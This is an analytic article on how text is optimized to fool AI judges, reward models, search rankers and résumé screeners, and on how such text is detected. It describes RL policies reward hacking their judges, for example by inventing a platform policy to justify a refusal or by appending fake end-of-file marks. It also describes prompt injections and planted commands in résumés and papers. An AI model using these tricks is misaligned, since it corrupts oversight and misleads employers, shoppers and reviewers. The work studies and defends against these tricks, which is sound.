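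How the step scores are combined into a single reward affects which tricks raise it. In *Stop Summation* (2025), adding up the scores encouraged steps that only described thinking and solved nothing. Other ways of assigning credit led to one enormous step or to no real steps. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy collapsed around iteration 30 and began to submit blank lines. In *ScalePRM* (2025), policies learned within 50 to 100 steps to get full reward by attempting the assigned problem and then appending another that was already solved.

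A rule that allowed only one final answer, with nothing after it, stopped that last trick. With such rules in place, training with one of the *ScalePRM* reward models produced a better policy than training with a check against the correct solutions. Process rewards can be useful, but their success may depend on simple rules outside the reward model.

### What intent and access change

A policy in training has only black-box access, but it gets far more attempts than the outside attackers. Each run in the exposure experiment produced 76,800 scored answers, whereas BITE and TAP typically tried a few dozen versions of a text. The policy also doesn't have to find a new text for every question, because a habit that scores well on one question carries over to the next.

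An outside attacker can submit a string that no model would normally write, such as the output of a gradient search. A policy can be rewarded only for what it produces, so a string that always fools the judge may never affect training. Anyone testing a judge against outside attackers should therefore look for the texts it accepts most often. Anyone preparing a training run also needs to know how often the policy writes those texts.

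A policy can learn any of the tricks above without having beliefs about a judge. It can repeat "{" just because training made that output more likely. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from *reward-seeking*, where a model acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain coding style and the user or developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in the copies' behavior shows whose preference the model follows.

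In checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training, the model sided with the grader more often as reinforcement learning continued. Late in the run, whether it kept a promise not to use a forbidden tool also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

Such a model might find flaws in a different way. A policy that only repeats what worked has to produce a trick by chance before training can reinforce it, and exposure measures how often that happens. Low exposure would be less reassuring for a policy that reasons about its judge, because it could try something it has almost never written before. This is a conjecture, since Højmark and colleagues measured whose wishes a model follows, not whether it searches for a judge's flaws.

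## Whether winning text transfers between models and between roles

A trick that a policy learns against one judge may fail against every other. *Transfer* means success against a selector that the attacker did not optimize for, which can differ in its model, prompt, or role. Suppose a seller finds a sentence that lifts a camera to the top of a shopping assistant's list. The shop might switch to a different language model, or keep the model and reword its prompt. The same model might also read the sentence in another role, such as an agent reading the description of a camera-rental tool.

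The only direct way to test whether judges, screeners, rankers, tool selectors and reward models share a weakness is to take text that wins in one role and try it on a model in another. A text that works on ten rankers could still exploit something specific to ranking.

Shi and colleagues used similar loss functions to attack judges and tool selectors, but they optimized new text for each role. Their results therefore don't show that text that works on a judge would also work on an agent.

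### From one model to another

Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested planted commands on three small or mid-sized open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 families, and on two models they class as frontier, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or changed the verdict.

They used four attacks. The first was just a command to give a score of 10. The second put a string of long, rare words before the command, a trick from the winning entry in a public competition. The third preceded the command with text that suited the task. The fourth used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varied the text and kept the versions that worked best on a particular judge.

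| Attack | Open models, direct | From one open model to another | Frontier models, direct | From open to frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare command | 61.4% | 62.6% | 31.1% | 28.7% |
| Rare words, then command | 50.6% | 50.5% | 27.0% | 22.4% |
| Disguised command | 61.0% | 61.0% | 39.9% | 32.5% |
| Genetic search | 68.1% | 58.3% | 44.3% | 35.2% |

Maloyan and Namiot conclude that attacks transfer well between open models. However, the first three attacks were not tuned to any model, so trying them on a second model is just another direct test, and their success rates are nearly the same. Only the genetic search tuned its text to a model, so only its results can be used to measure what tuning adds and what is lost in transfer. Its success rate fell by about ten points on other open models, which left it slightly behind the bare command. On the frontier models it fell by nine points but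 stayed above the bare command's rate.

These figures are rough. The paper gives a margin of error of about four points for success rates near 60% in 200 trials, but sampling error alone would be nearly seven points. The bare command was also the same whichever model it came from, yet it was recorded as transferring to open models in 62.6% of cases from other open models and only 45.3% from frontier models. The gap between open and frontier models is too large for such problems to explain, but it was measured on two frontier models that newer ones have long since replaced.

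Attacks on images lose more of their effect when they move to another model. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026) changed the pixels of pictures so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They computed the changes on a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that reads both images and text. When that version judged how well a picture matched its description, the changes raised the scores by 9 to 14 points out of 100 across six scoring methods. With the 32-billion-parameter version as judge, the gains were 4 to 11 points.

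The researchers tested GPT-5 on three of the scoring methods and found gains of 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points. The paper calls this robust transfer. But random noise raised one of the scores from the larger Qwen model by 0.78, so the GPT-5 result is weak evidence of any transfer.

Text written for search rankers transferred better. *Led to Mislead* (Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRAFT, which trains a language model to write a sentence that lifts a document in search results. All the training feedback came from MiniLM, a small cross-encoder. The researchers inserted the sentences into documents that MiniLM had ranked between 51st and 100th and counted how many reached the top ten. They repeated the count with four rankers not used in training. The table also shows an older attack, Brittle-BERT, which inserts a few trigger tokens instead of a fluent sentence.

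| Ranker | Type | Top ten with CRAFT | Top ten with trigger tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | Cross-encoder | 44.5% | 12.9% |
| DistilRoBERTa | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 16.1% |
| ELECTRA | Cross-encoder | 43.1% | 18.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding | Embedding model | 27.6% | 6.2% |
| RankLLM | Language model | 19.0% | 0.6% |

After the two weakest attacks in the comparison, under 3% of these documents were in the top ten with any of the four new rankers, so few can have started there. CRAFT's success rate barely fell on the other cross-encoders but dropped by more than half on the language model. On two further sets of queries, success fell from about 80% with MiniLM to about 41% with the language model.

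The trigger tokens worked on all three cross-encoders but almost never on the language model. They probably exploit the way one type of model processes text, whereas a fluent sentence about the query's topic gives any ranker some evidence that the document is relevant. The GEO-BENCH comparison showed a similar divide between language models and a cross-encoder.

### From one prompt or format to another

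StealthRank's smaller gain under another evaluation script suggests that a new prompt or format can weaken an attack even when the model stays the same. The image attack worked better across formats. Wang and colleagues optimized it mainly to make the model answer "Yes" to simple questions about the picture, but it also raised scores from multiple-choice questions and direct ratings, by amounts that depended on the model. On LLaVA-1.5, another model that reads images, the gain was 36 points when the score came from a single yes/no question, but only 1 to 4 points when the judge wrote out a rating. The ratings had less room to rise because they started at 84 to 89 points, while the yes/no score started at 63.

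The clearest case of text that survived changes of prompt comes from a policy that found it during training.

### From a training reward to a public benchmark

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, used OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce the grades it gave answers, on a scale from 0 to 9. Some of these smaller judges gave only a number, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating gpt-oss-120b's. Each smaller judge then supplied the reward for training three small policies, and gpt-oss-120b scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

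Most policies trained with judges that gave only a number reached the maximum reward of 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually collapsed. Larger judges, with up to 14 billion parameters, delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores rose, so by the scores alone the training appeared to have worked. The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

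Liu and colleagues then read the answers. One request was for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The model trained from Llama 3.1 8B refused, saying that a platform policy didn't allow it to write text. It then added a line marking the end of the response, a comment that the response had correctly refused, and an invented policy that banned exactly this request. In its reasoning, gpt-oss-120b treated the invented policy as real, concluded that refusing was correct and gave the answer a 9. The researchers inspected 100 examples by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

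They also ran this policy on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from a baseline chatbot. The judge, format and mix of questions all differed from those in training. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, close behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4% and ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on a set of hard prompts that includes programming and mathematics. Even that is suspiciously high for its size, because the much larger Llama 4 Maverick scored 13.2%.

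Another Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the hard prompts. It used a different trick, writing fake end-of-file marks, praising its own answer and restating the user's request with extra requirements that its answer met. GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own and to prefer the answer that met them.

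The refusal trick still fooled gpt-oss-120b after the researchers revised the judge's prompt. The original prompt already enclosed the answer between markers and told the judge to give very poor marks to text crafted to win a high score. The researchers changed its format, content and structure, added warnings about this specific pattern, and put rules in the system prompt, which models are trained to prioritize.

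The winning text's success with gpt-oss-120b seems to depend on how the small judges learned to reason. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges by reinforcement learning alone, without showing them gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, the policies again fooled only the judge that rewarded them. Yet the 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost as well as before, scoring 85.1 instead of 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement. Policies also did better on the gold score when their judge reasoned for longer, improving as the average length rose from about 43 tokens to 200 and then to nearly 1,000.

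When a non-reasoning judge was given a list of criteria written by gpt-oss-120b, its agreement rose to 89.7, but policies trained with it still fooled only that judge. The most plausible explanation is that a small judge that imitates a large one's reasoning also inherits its mistakes, so a policy that finds these mistakes in the small judge can exploit them in the large one.

GPT-4.1 took no part in the training, so imitation can't explain the benchmark result. But gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both come from OpenAI and may have similar training. Arena-Hard also offers Gemini 2.5 as a judge, which would have tested transfer to another company's model, but the researchers used GPT-4.1 because its results are easier to reproduce. The policies trained from two Qwen models did worse on the benchmark, so the outcome also depends on the policy.

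Going from supplying a reward to grading a benchmark is a small change of role, because in both roles a language model grades a chatbot's answer to a request. The model that supplied the reward also wrote out its reasoning, whereas the more common kind of reward model outputs a single number.

In one experiment, an attack on a judge also worked on a dedicated reward model, though only with images. Wang and colleagues altered unsafe pictures so that Qwen2.5-VL, acting as a judge, would rate them as safe. The same changes raised the pictures' average safety score under LLaVA-Reward, a reward model, from 34.8 to 61.7. Its developers built LLaVA-Reward from Qwen2.5-VL, so the two probably share many flaws despite their different roles.

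### The same insertions in search and judging

Tamber and Lin (2025), in *Illusions of Relevance*, compared roles that are further apart. They tried the same kinds of inserted text on five embedding models that retrieve passages, four rerankers that reorder a list of 100 retrieved passages, and two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, that judge relevance on a scale from 0 to 3.

One attack inserted the query into a random passage, which makes an irrelevant text look relevant. The other inserted a random sentence into a passage that answered the query, which lets an attacker hide a message in a good text. The table gives the share of altered passages that ranked in the top five or, for the judges, scored at least 2.

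| Insertion | Five retrievers | Four rerankers | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, once at the start of a random passage | 0–18% | 9–37% | 0% | 1% |
| Query, three times at the start | 34–47% | 43–61% | 0% | 1% |
| Random sentence at the start of a relevant passage | 33–66% | 42–74% | 98% | 60% |
| Two random sentences at the start | 16–39% | 29–56% | 99% | 62% |
| Random sentence at the end | 54–84% | 88–97% | 96% | 60% |

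Repeating the query in a random passage, much like keyword stuffing, often put the passage in the top five for retrievers and rerankers but almost never fooled the judges. Inserting only the query's main words gave similar results, except that Llama 3.1 8B gave 22% of the passages a score of at least 2 when those words came at the end of a jumble of random words.

The random sentence got past retrievers, rerankers and GPT-4o, but its effect depended on the model. Adding a second one made the passage less likely to rank in the top five with every retriever and reranker, as it should, but made no real difference to GPT-4o's scores. The retrievers and rerankers penalized a sentence less when it came at the end, whereas GPT-4o penalized it less at the start, giving 53% of those passages a perfect 3, compared with 31% when the sentence came at the end.

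The rates for rankers and judges aren't directly comparable, because a passage has to beat others to reach a ranker's top five, whereas a judge can give every passage a 3. A score of 2 may even be fair for a passage with one stray sentence, since it still answers the query, but a 3 is harder to justify.

Tamber and Lin conclude that the flaw spans different architectures and roles. Their results support this for stray sentences but not for repeated queries. The experiment also can't separate the effect of role from that of model, because the retrievers and rerankers were small specialized models and the judges were general-purpose ones. A language model acting as a ranker might ignore repeated queries, as GPT-4o did as a judge.

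### Three explanations for transfer

The simplest explanation for transfer is that the models have a common origin. Models of the same family share training data and often design, and the image attack worked across sizes of Qwen2.5-VL but hardly worked on GPT-5. A model can also pick up another model's flaws by training on its output, as the small reasoning judges apparently did. Shared data may also explain part of CRAFT's success, since the MiniLM and ELECTRA rankers were both trained on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages that also supplied the test documents.

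Another possibility is that language models share a bias toward text written by language models. Laurito and colleagues reported in 2025 that models choosing between two descriptions of the same thing tend to choose the one written by a model over the one written by a person. They used 109 products, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries. The same five models wrote the model descriptions and made the choices.

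Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalyzed their data to find out whether each model favors its own writing in particular. For author model i and choosing model j, the analysis splits the share of choices that go to the model's text into

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij.

Here μ is the overall average, a_i measures how attractive model i's writing is to every chooser, and b_j measures how strongly model j favors model-written text in general. γ applies only when a model judges its own text, and measures any extra preference for that text. The remainder e_ij is noise.

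Across the three sets, γ was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). To see whether chance could produce such a value, Żatuchin reassigned which chooser counted as the author of each text in all 120 possible ways, and 17 of them gave a value at least as large. The test would have detected a true preference of five points 97% of the time, so one that large is unlikely, but the data can't rule out a preference of two or three points.

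The models' shared preference for model-written text was far larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Averaged over all authors and choosers, models picked the model-written version about 78% of the time for products, but only 63% for films and 61% for abstracts.

A seller can write one text for all models if they prefer the same writing, but text tuned for one would tend to do worse with the others if each preferred its own prose. Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, so the answer matters to that business. The data are public, and figures recomputed from them match the published ones. The five models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the finding may not hold for current ones.

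Other evidence on self-preference is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, models answering questions favored passages they had written by about 15 points. But such passages repeat claims the model would already make, so the model may favor their content rather than their style. Żatuchin also cites studies in which models favored related models by 3 to 12 points, and work on hiring by Xu and colleagues in which self-preference varied from model to model.

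Experiments with passages written by GPT-4o are consistent with different models favoring similar text. When Tamber and Lin inserted the random sentence into such passages, each about 100 words long, GPT-4o gave 99% of them a perfect score, compared with 53% when they used passages from the collection. The share ranked in the top five also rose for all nine retrievers and rerankers, none of which had written the passages. The reason may be relevance rather than style, because GPT-4o was told to make each passage perfectly relevant to the query.

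Yang and colleagues found that style edits tuned to one judge mostly failed with others. Models could still have a shared taste, because the starting answers in that study came from a language model and so already had whatever advantage model-written prose provides. The edits could add only what each judge individually favored. Models may well disagree about italics and emoji but agree on which of two quite different texts is better.

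The third explanation is that generative models all learn to follow instructions, and none reliably ignores instructions inside the text it is judging. This would explain why the planted commands worked on several models, and why gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 both apparently treated the invented policy as a real rule. It can't explain results on embedding models and cross-encoders, which compute a number and can't follow instructions.

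Each of these explanations accounts for only some of the winning texts. A shared taste could help a polished product description win, but it can't explain why a judge accepts a colon as an answer. Instruction-following could explain why a command works in both a résumé and a scientific paper, but not why a ranker rewards repeated keywords. The evidence so far fits several partly overlapping weaknesses better than a single one.

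### Missing comparisons between roles

The five roles form ten pairs, and the experiments described so far test the same text, or the same kind of inserted text, in only two of them. Liu and colleagues cover training rewards and judges, and Tamber and Lin cover rankers and judges. None of the experiments tests whether winning text transfers between résumé screening or tool selection and any other role, or between rankers and reward models.

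The indirect evidence for these pairs is mixed. Planted commands have worked on screeners, judges and tool selectors, but superlatives helped tools and hurt product listings. Those experiments differed in more than the role, so they can't establish whether text that wins in one role also wins in another.

A direct test of transfer between roles would keep the model fixed and change only its task. Most winning texts are too specific for this. A sentence about a camera's lens, for example, makes no sense in a résumé. But a planted command or a claim such as "widely recommended by experts" fits almost anywhere. An experimenter could add the same claim to a résumé, a tool description, a product listing and a chatbot's answer, and compare its effect in each with that of neutral filler of the same length. Repeating this with a dozen models would show whether the models it sways in one role are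 also swayed in the others.

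## What happens when many competitors optimize at once

Any competitor can use a phrase that sways many models. But most experiments so far changed one text and left its rivals alone, including the one in which Bagga and colleagues' rewritten product listings gained half a place. Such results don't predict what happens when many people manipulate their texts, because a text can rise in a ranking only if another falls.

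Suppose ten equally good candidates apply for a job, and k of them use a trick that always puts its users ahead of everyone else. The users fill the top k places in random order, so each has a 1/k chance of coming first, compared with 10% if nobody used the trick. Their average place is (k + 1)/2 instead of 5.5, a gain of (10 − k)/2 places. The other candidates each lose k/2 places on average.

| Users of the trick | A user's chance of first place | Average places a user gains | Average places a non-user loses |
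|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 20% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 11% | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 0 | no non-users left |

The trick remains just as tempting as the gain shrinks. If j of the other nine candidates use it, a candidate who abstains has an expected place of (11 + j)/2, and one who joins them has an expected place of (j + 2)/2. Using the trick therefore improves a candidate's expected place by 4.5, whatever j is. But when all ten use it, nobody gains, and if it takes time or money, all ten are worse off than if none had used it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Nestaas and colleagues found one among websites that attack each other's rankings in AI search.

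### One added sentence in ten résumés

Baxi and colleagues tested such a contest with invented résumés that shared a template. Years of experience stood for quality, and the job required at least five. All ten candidates in the equal pool had five years, while the mixed pool had five candidates with five years and five with ten. The sentence added to a résumé was either praise ("This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate") or a command to rate the candidate above all others, whatever the résumé contained. The table shows the average number of places gained when one candidate added a sentence and, in brackets, the share of rounds in which that candidate rose.

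| Model | Candidate who added the sentence | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Any, equal pool | 4.2 (86%) | 4.1 (85%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ten years, mixed pool | 1.5 (59%) | 2.0 (79%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Five years, mixed pool | 3.0 (41%) | 6.5 (93%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Any, equal pool | 0.6 (7%) | 2.4 (60%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Ten years, mixed pool | 0.1 (14%) | 1.0 (49%) |
| GPT-4o-mini | Five years, mixed pool | 0.0 (7%) | 2.6 (46%) |

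In the equal pool, even an unbeatable trick would gain only 4.5 places on average, and both sentences gained nearly that much with DeepSeek. The praise mostly had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed the command.

The paper's abstract describes weaker candidates as "occasionally" outranking stronger ones, but with DeepSeek and the command, this was the normal outcome. Five candidates out of ten can't have an average place worse than eighth, so after a gain of 6.5 places, the weaker candidates finished at 1.5 or better on average. Praise worked less often, but its average gain of 3.0 places came from rises in only 41% of rounds, so the average rise was about seven places. There are only four other weaker candidates to pass, so a climb that large requires passing at least three stronger ones.

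Baxi and colleagues then varied how many candidates added a sentence and tested every possible group of each size, for example all 252 groups of five. In the equal pool with DeepSeek, gains and success rates fell steadily as more candidates added a sentence, and the success rate approached zero once about eight did. With GPT-4o-mini, the command's effect declined in the same way, while the praise had little effect to begin with. The pattern was the same in a pool where everyone had ten years of experience.

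The researchers conclude that screening becomes more resilient as manipulation spreads. Part of the decline in manipulation's effect is arithmetic, because when all ten candidates in a list add a sentence, their average gain in rank is always zero, however easily the model is swayed. The success rate is more informative. If the model had reshuffled the equal candidates at random, about 45% would have risen, so a rate near zero suggests that it ranked them in almost the same order as before anyone added a sentence.

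The mixed pool provides better evidence of resilience. If all five weaker candidates used an unbeatable trick, each would gain five places, moving from the bottom five to the top five. With praise, their gains instead fell toward zero as more of them used it, so experience apparently determined the order again. The command gave them larger gains at first, but those also shrank.

These results cover one job, two models and two short sentences. The paper also doesn't report what happened to the candidates who added nothing, although they are the ones who lose places.

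### Sellers who all rewrite their listings

Rewriting a listing gives a much smaller advantage. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering retail products, video games, books, web questions, news and debates. GPT-4o-mini rewrote documents in styles taken mostly from the original work on generative engine optimization. GPT-4o-mini or Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered each query, and the benchmark measured how much earlier the answer cited a rewritten document.

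When only one document changed, three combinations of style and subject gave a statistically significant gain, all with GPT-4o-mini. Adding a summary for language models raised retail products by an average of 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and combining several styles raised retail products by 0.18. Even the summary left 61% of retail products where they were, raised 26% and lowered 13%. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, no style gave a significant gain, and every style lowered retail products on average.

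The order of the documents in the model's input had a far larger effect. Moving a retail product to the front raised its ranking by 2.77 places with GPT-4o-mini and 1.61 with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Sellers may therefore gain more by improving their position in the underlying search than by rewriting for the language model, but only one seller can be first.

Puerto and colleagues increased the share of documents using the two most successful styles from 10% to 100%, or from one seller to ten. They tested retail products and video games with GPT-4o-mini. The average gain per seller using a style shrank steadily as more sellers adopted it, and approached zero when all ten had.

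The résumé and product experiments therefore show the same decline from very different starting points. One sentence on a résumé gained as much as 4.2 places in the equal pool, while the best rewrite of a product listing gained about a third of a place. The choice of model explains part of this difference. Both experiments used GPT-4o-mini, and praise gained little with that model in either: 0.6 places for equal résumés, and 0.1 for retail listings rewritten in an authoritative tone. *C-SEO Bench* didn't test commands, which produced GPT-4o-mini's larger gains in the résumé experiment. Real products also differ from each other more than ten résumés written from one template do, so wording has fewer ties to break.

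The settings also differ in whether readers can benefit when everyone optimizes. Adding the same praise to ten résumés makes them longer but no more informative, whereas ten clearer product descriptions could help shoppers even if no seller moves up the ranking. The contest for places is zero-sum, as Puerto and colleagues say, but the benefit to shoppers may not be. The researchers didn't measure whether people got better recommendations.

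### Who bears the cost

People who don't optimize are the first to lose. If ten candidates are equally good, an employer loses nothing when a trick changes their order, but an honest applicant may lose an interview. This can happen even when nobody intends a trick. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) simulated hiring in which a model picked four of ten candidates. The model chose candidates who had used that same model to write their résumés more often than those who had written their own. Baxi and colleagues note that people who already face barriers may have less access to coaching or AI tools.

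When candidates differ in quality, the employer loses too, because weaker candidates take places from stronger ones. Preventing this costs money. The law firm Mintz (2026) advises employers to inspect files for hidden content, keep people involved in decisions and ask vendors how they defend against manipulation. These measures use up some of the time that automated screening was meant to save. Greenhouse's *How Real Talent protects candidates and companies from fraud in hiring* (2026) calls the situation a "doom loop", in which applicants use AI to get through screening and recruiters use it to cope with the applications. Greenhouse sells a product meant to fix this.

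People who rely on an AI system's recommendation may never learn that anyone influenced it. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that 31 companies in 14 industries had hidden instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons. When someone clicks such a button, the instruction is meant to make their AI assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The person may later ask the same assistant about health or money and get biased advice.

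### Is it self-defense?

Some applicants argue that tricking AI screeners is a fair response to being screened by AI. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), an article republished from The New York Times, describes Fame Razak, a technology consultant in London who added instructions to his résumé calling him "exceptionally well qualified". He received five interview invitations within days and defended this tactic by pointing out that recruitment agencies use AI to screen résumés. The contest model partly supports this argument. An applicant who can't see how the screening works or appeal against it, and who suspects that others are cheating, expects to lose places by staying honest.

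Applicants' suspicion that their rivals are cheating may be exaggerated. Fortune (2025) reported on a Greenhouse survey in which 41% of US job seekers admitted to using hidden text or prompt injections, while Zhang and colleagues flagged hidden text in only about 1% of real résumés. The survey relied on self-reports, and someone who has tried the trick once may not use it in every application. But such a large gap suggests that the survey is a poor guide to what rivals submit. Honest applicants who keep seeing the 41% figure could decide that they need to cheat.

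Researchers make a similar case, and Keuper notes that some commentators call the prompts hidden in their papers "self-defense". *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, quotes an author whose paper was rejected after a review that appeared to be entirely machine-written. The other two reviewers had leaned toward acceptance, and the editors didn't bring in a replacement reviewer.

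In an article for the publishing-services company Enago, Nair quotes a reply from organizers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), who compare the manipulation to bribery. An author who offers a reviewer a bribe commits misconduct even though the reviewer isn't allowed to take it, and a reviewer's misuse of AI likewise doesn't entitle the author to manipulate the review.

Competition adds a second objection to planted commands, which also applies when job applicants use them. Self-defense normally harms the attacker, but a planted command mainly harms other applicants, who didn't choose the screening system either. In the mixed pool, the command helped weaker candidates more than stronger ones, so widespread use would not reliably help good candidates the system had overlooked.

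This objection doesn't apply to an applicant who rewords a true qualification so that a crude filter recognizes it, because the rewording makes the ranking more accurate. Unfair screening also justifies demanding, for example, that the employer explain its criteria and have a person review the application, but it doesn't justify a false claim or a hidden command.

### What the published rules forbid

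In May 2026, Google added attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers to its definition of search spam, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Spam Policies Apply To AI Responses* (2026). The policy prohibits keyword stuffing and text hidden to manipulate search engines, but allows hidden text meant for screen readers. Sites that break the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. In its guide to AI search features, Google also applies its ban on mass-produced pages to those made mainly to manipulate AI answers.

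Microsoft rewrote its rules for Bing and Copilot in February 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, Microsoft now recognizes generative engine optimization by name and recommends stating facts directly and putting essential information near the top of a page. It prohibits prompt injection and "artificially engineered language", which includes content designed to trigger citations. Recommended and prohibited writing can be hard to tell apart, since a publisher who moves a key fact to the top also hopes for a citation. Google's test of a page's main purpose has the same problem, but anyone can check whether text is hidden.

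Scientific conferences have stricter rules:

| Conference | Rule for authors | Stated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | No text intended to manipulate language models | Possible rejection of all of an author's submissions, even if some co-authors didn't know |
| NeurIPS 2026 | No prompt injection or other manipulation of reviewing | None stated alongside the rule |
| ICLR 2026 | A hidden request for a good review counts as attempted collusion | Possible rejection; if the request works, the reviewer is also accountable |

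These rules come from ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, the NeurIPS (2026) handbook and ICLR's policy on language models. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for its 2027 meeting focuses on disclosing AI use and doesn't mention hidden prompts, but authors must still follow ICLR's Code of Ethics, which was the basis for the 2026 rule.

The contest model shows why ICML might threaten to reject an author's other papers. Suppose ten equal papers compete for one place, and only one author uses an unbeatable trick. If the conference catches the trick with probability p and rejects only that paper, the author wins with probability 1 − p, compared with 10% if honest. To deter cheating, the conference must then catch more than 90% of cases. If the author would also lose two other papers that were certain to be accepted, and values all three equally, catching more than 30% is enough.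 However, this deterrent can punish co-authors who did nothing wrong.

ICML has also used hidden prompts itself, putting them in all papers submitted in 2026 to catch reviewers who used AI after agreeing not to. Unlike an author's hidden request for praise, these prompts only expose machine-written reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by 506 reviewers who had submitted papers of their own. A critic quoted in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) objected that this puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't solve the larger problems of peer review.

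Clear rules for job applicants are harder to find. The hiring-software company Breezy HR advises employers to allow AI help with drafting and formatting but ban hidden text, commands to the model and tricks with file metadata. It also advises them to disclose how they screen. Applicants have not agreed to these guidelines, and recruiters can act without any published rule. One recruiter quoted in the article The Star republished finds hidden text almost every week and rejects those candidates. At least one recruiter rejected Razak after discovering his instructions.

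## Detecting manipulated text before it is judged

Rules against manipulation have little effect unless someone can detect violations. A platform can check each text before the selector reads it, then reject or demote the ones that look manipulated. Any such filter will miss some manipulated texts and flag some honest ones, and a stricter threshold will miss fewer manipulated texts but flag more honest ones.

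### Odd wording and listed words

A perplexity filter flags text that a language model predicts badly. For a text of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)),

where p is the probability the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. The garbled strings from gradient attacks often score high, but fluent rewrites don't. Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, set a threshold that only 1% of 120 honest web pages exceeded. On new pages, the filter flagged 15 of 616 that a program had rewritten to attract citations (2.4%) and 252 of 5,544 honest ones (4.5%). A flagged page was therefore less likely to be manipulated than a page picked at random.

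A word list flags phrases such as "top choice". It takes almost no compute, and a seller can easily see why it flagged a listing. But honest sellers also use such phrases, and a manipulator who knows the list can avoid them.

Trained classifiers learn from labeled examples, so they mostly recognize the kind of text they were trained on. An early version of the *SCI-Defense* paper, discussed below, tested a harmful-content classifier on 1,800 manipulated product listings. The classifier caught none of them, because a false claim of certification isn't harmful in the sense it had learned.

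### Comparing the page with its text

Hidden text can have ordinary wording, so finding it requires a different check. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a program that first searches the text stored in a PDF or web page for passages similar to ten typical phrases, such as a request for a positive review. It then makes an image of that part of the page, reads it with character-recognition software, and lists the stored words that are missing from the image. If these words overlap with the suspicious passage, the program reports a hidden prompt.

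This works however the writer hid the text. The program found the prompt in all 26 test documents, which hid it with white text, tiny text, text outside the page, doctored fonts and other tricks. In a test on 3,402 documents, about 0.09% of its results were false positives. A detector that reads only the stored text would also flag a paper that openly prints examples of prompt injection.

Searching for typical phrases keeps false alarms rare but limits what the program can find. Most of the hidden text in real résumés was lists of skills, which resemble none of the ten phrases. The comparison also needs both the stored text and the image of the page. As *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out, a detector that reads only the stored text may miss words that appear only as an image, and one that reads only the image may miss hidden text. These methods don't help against manipulation in plain view.

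### Asking a second model

A second language model can check text for visible manipulation, as in the work of Nimase and colleagues. Given a random description edited by the TAP search and a random original, their detector assigned the edited one a higher probability of manipulation 95% of the time. But at the threshold they used for filtering, it missed many edits. Among three kinds of rewrites, including those in an authoritative tone, it also tended to be less likely to catch the ones that worked. More than 90% of the products that these rewrites moved into first place passed the filter.

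The wording of the detection prompt also matters. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) replaced a prompt from earlier work with a simpler one, which caught every prompt injection in the paper's test. The paper used a separate prompt for fluent text that contained no injection.

In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to detect persuasion in product listings. The model scores each listing from 0 to 1 on five devices: stacked certifications and endorsements, appeals to what other buyers do, urgency, attacks on competitors, and step-by-step reasoning that leads the reader to one product. They instructed it to give a low score to a listing that plainly states one certification and a high score to one that piles up many.

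The overall score combines a weighted sum of the five with a rule for strong signals. If the highest of the five scores, m, is at least 0.65, the overall score is at least

0.5 + 0.6(m − 0.65).

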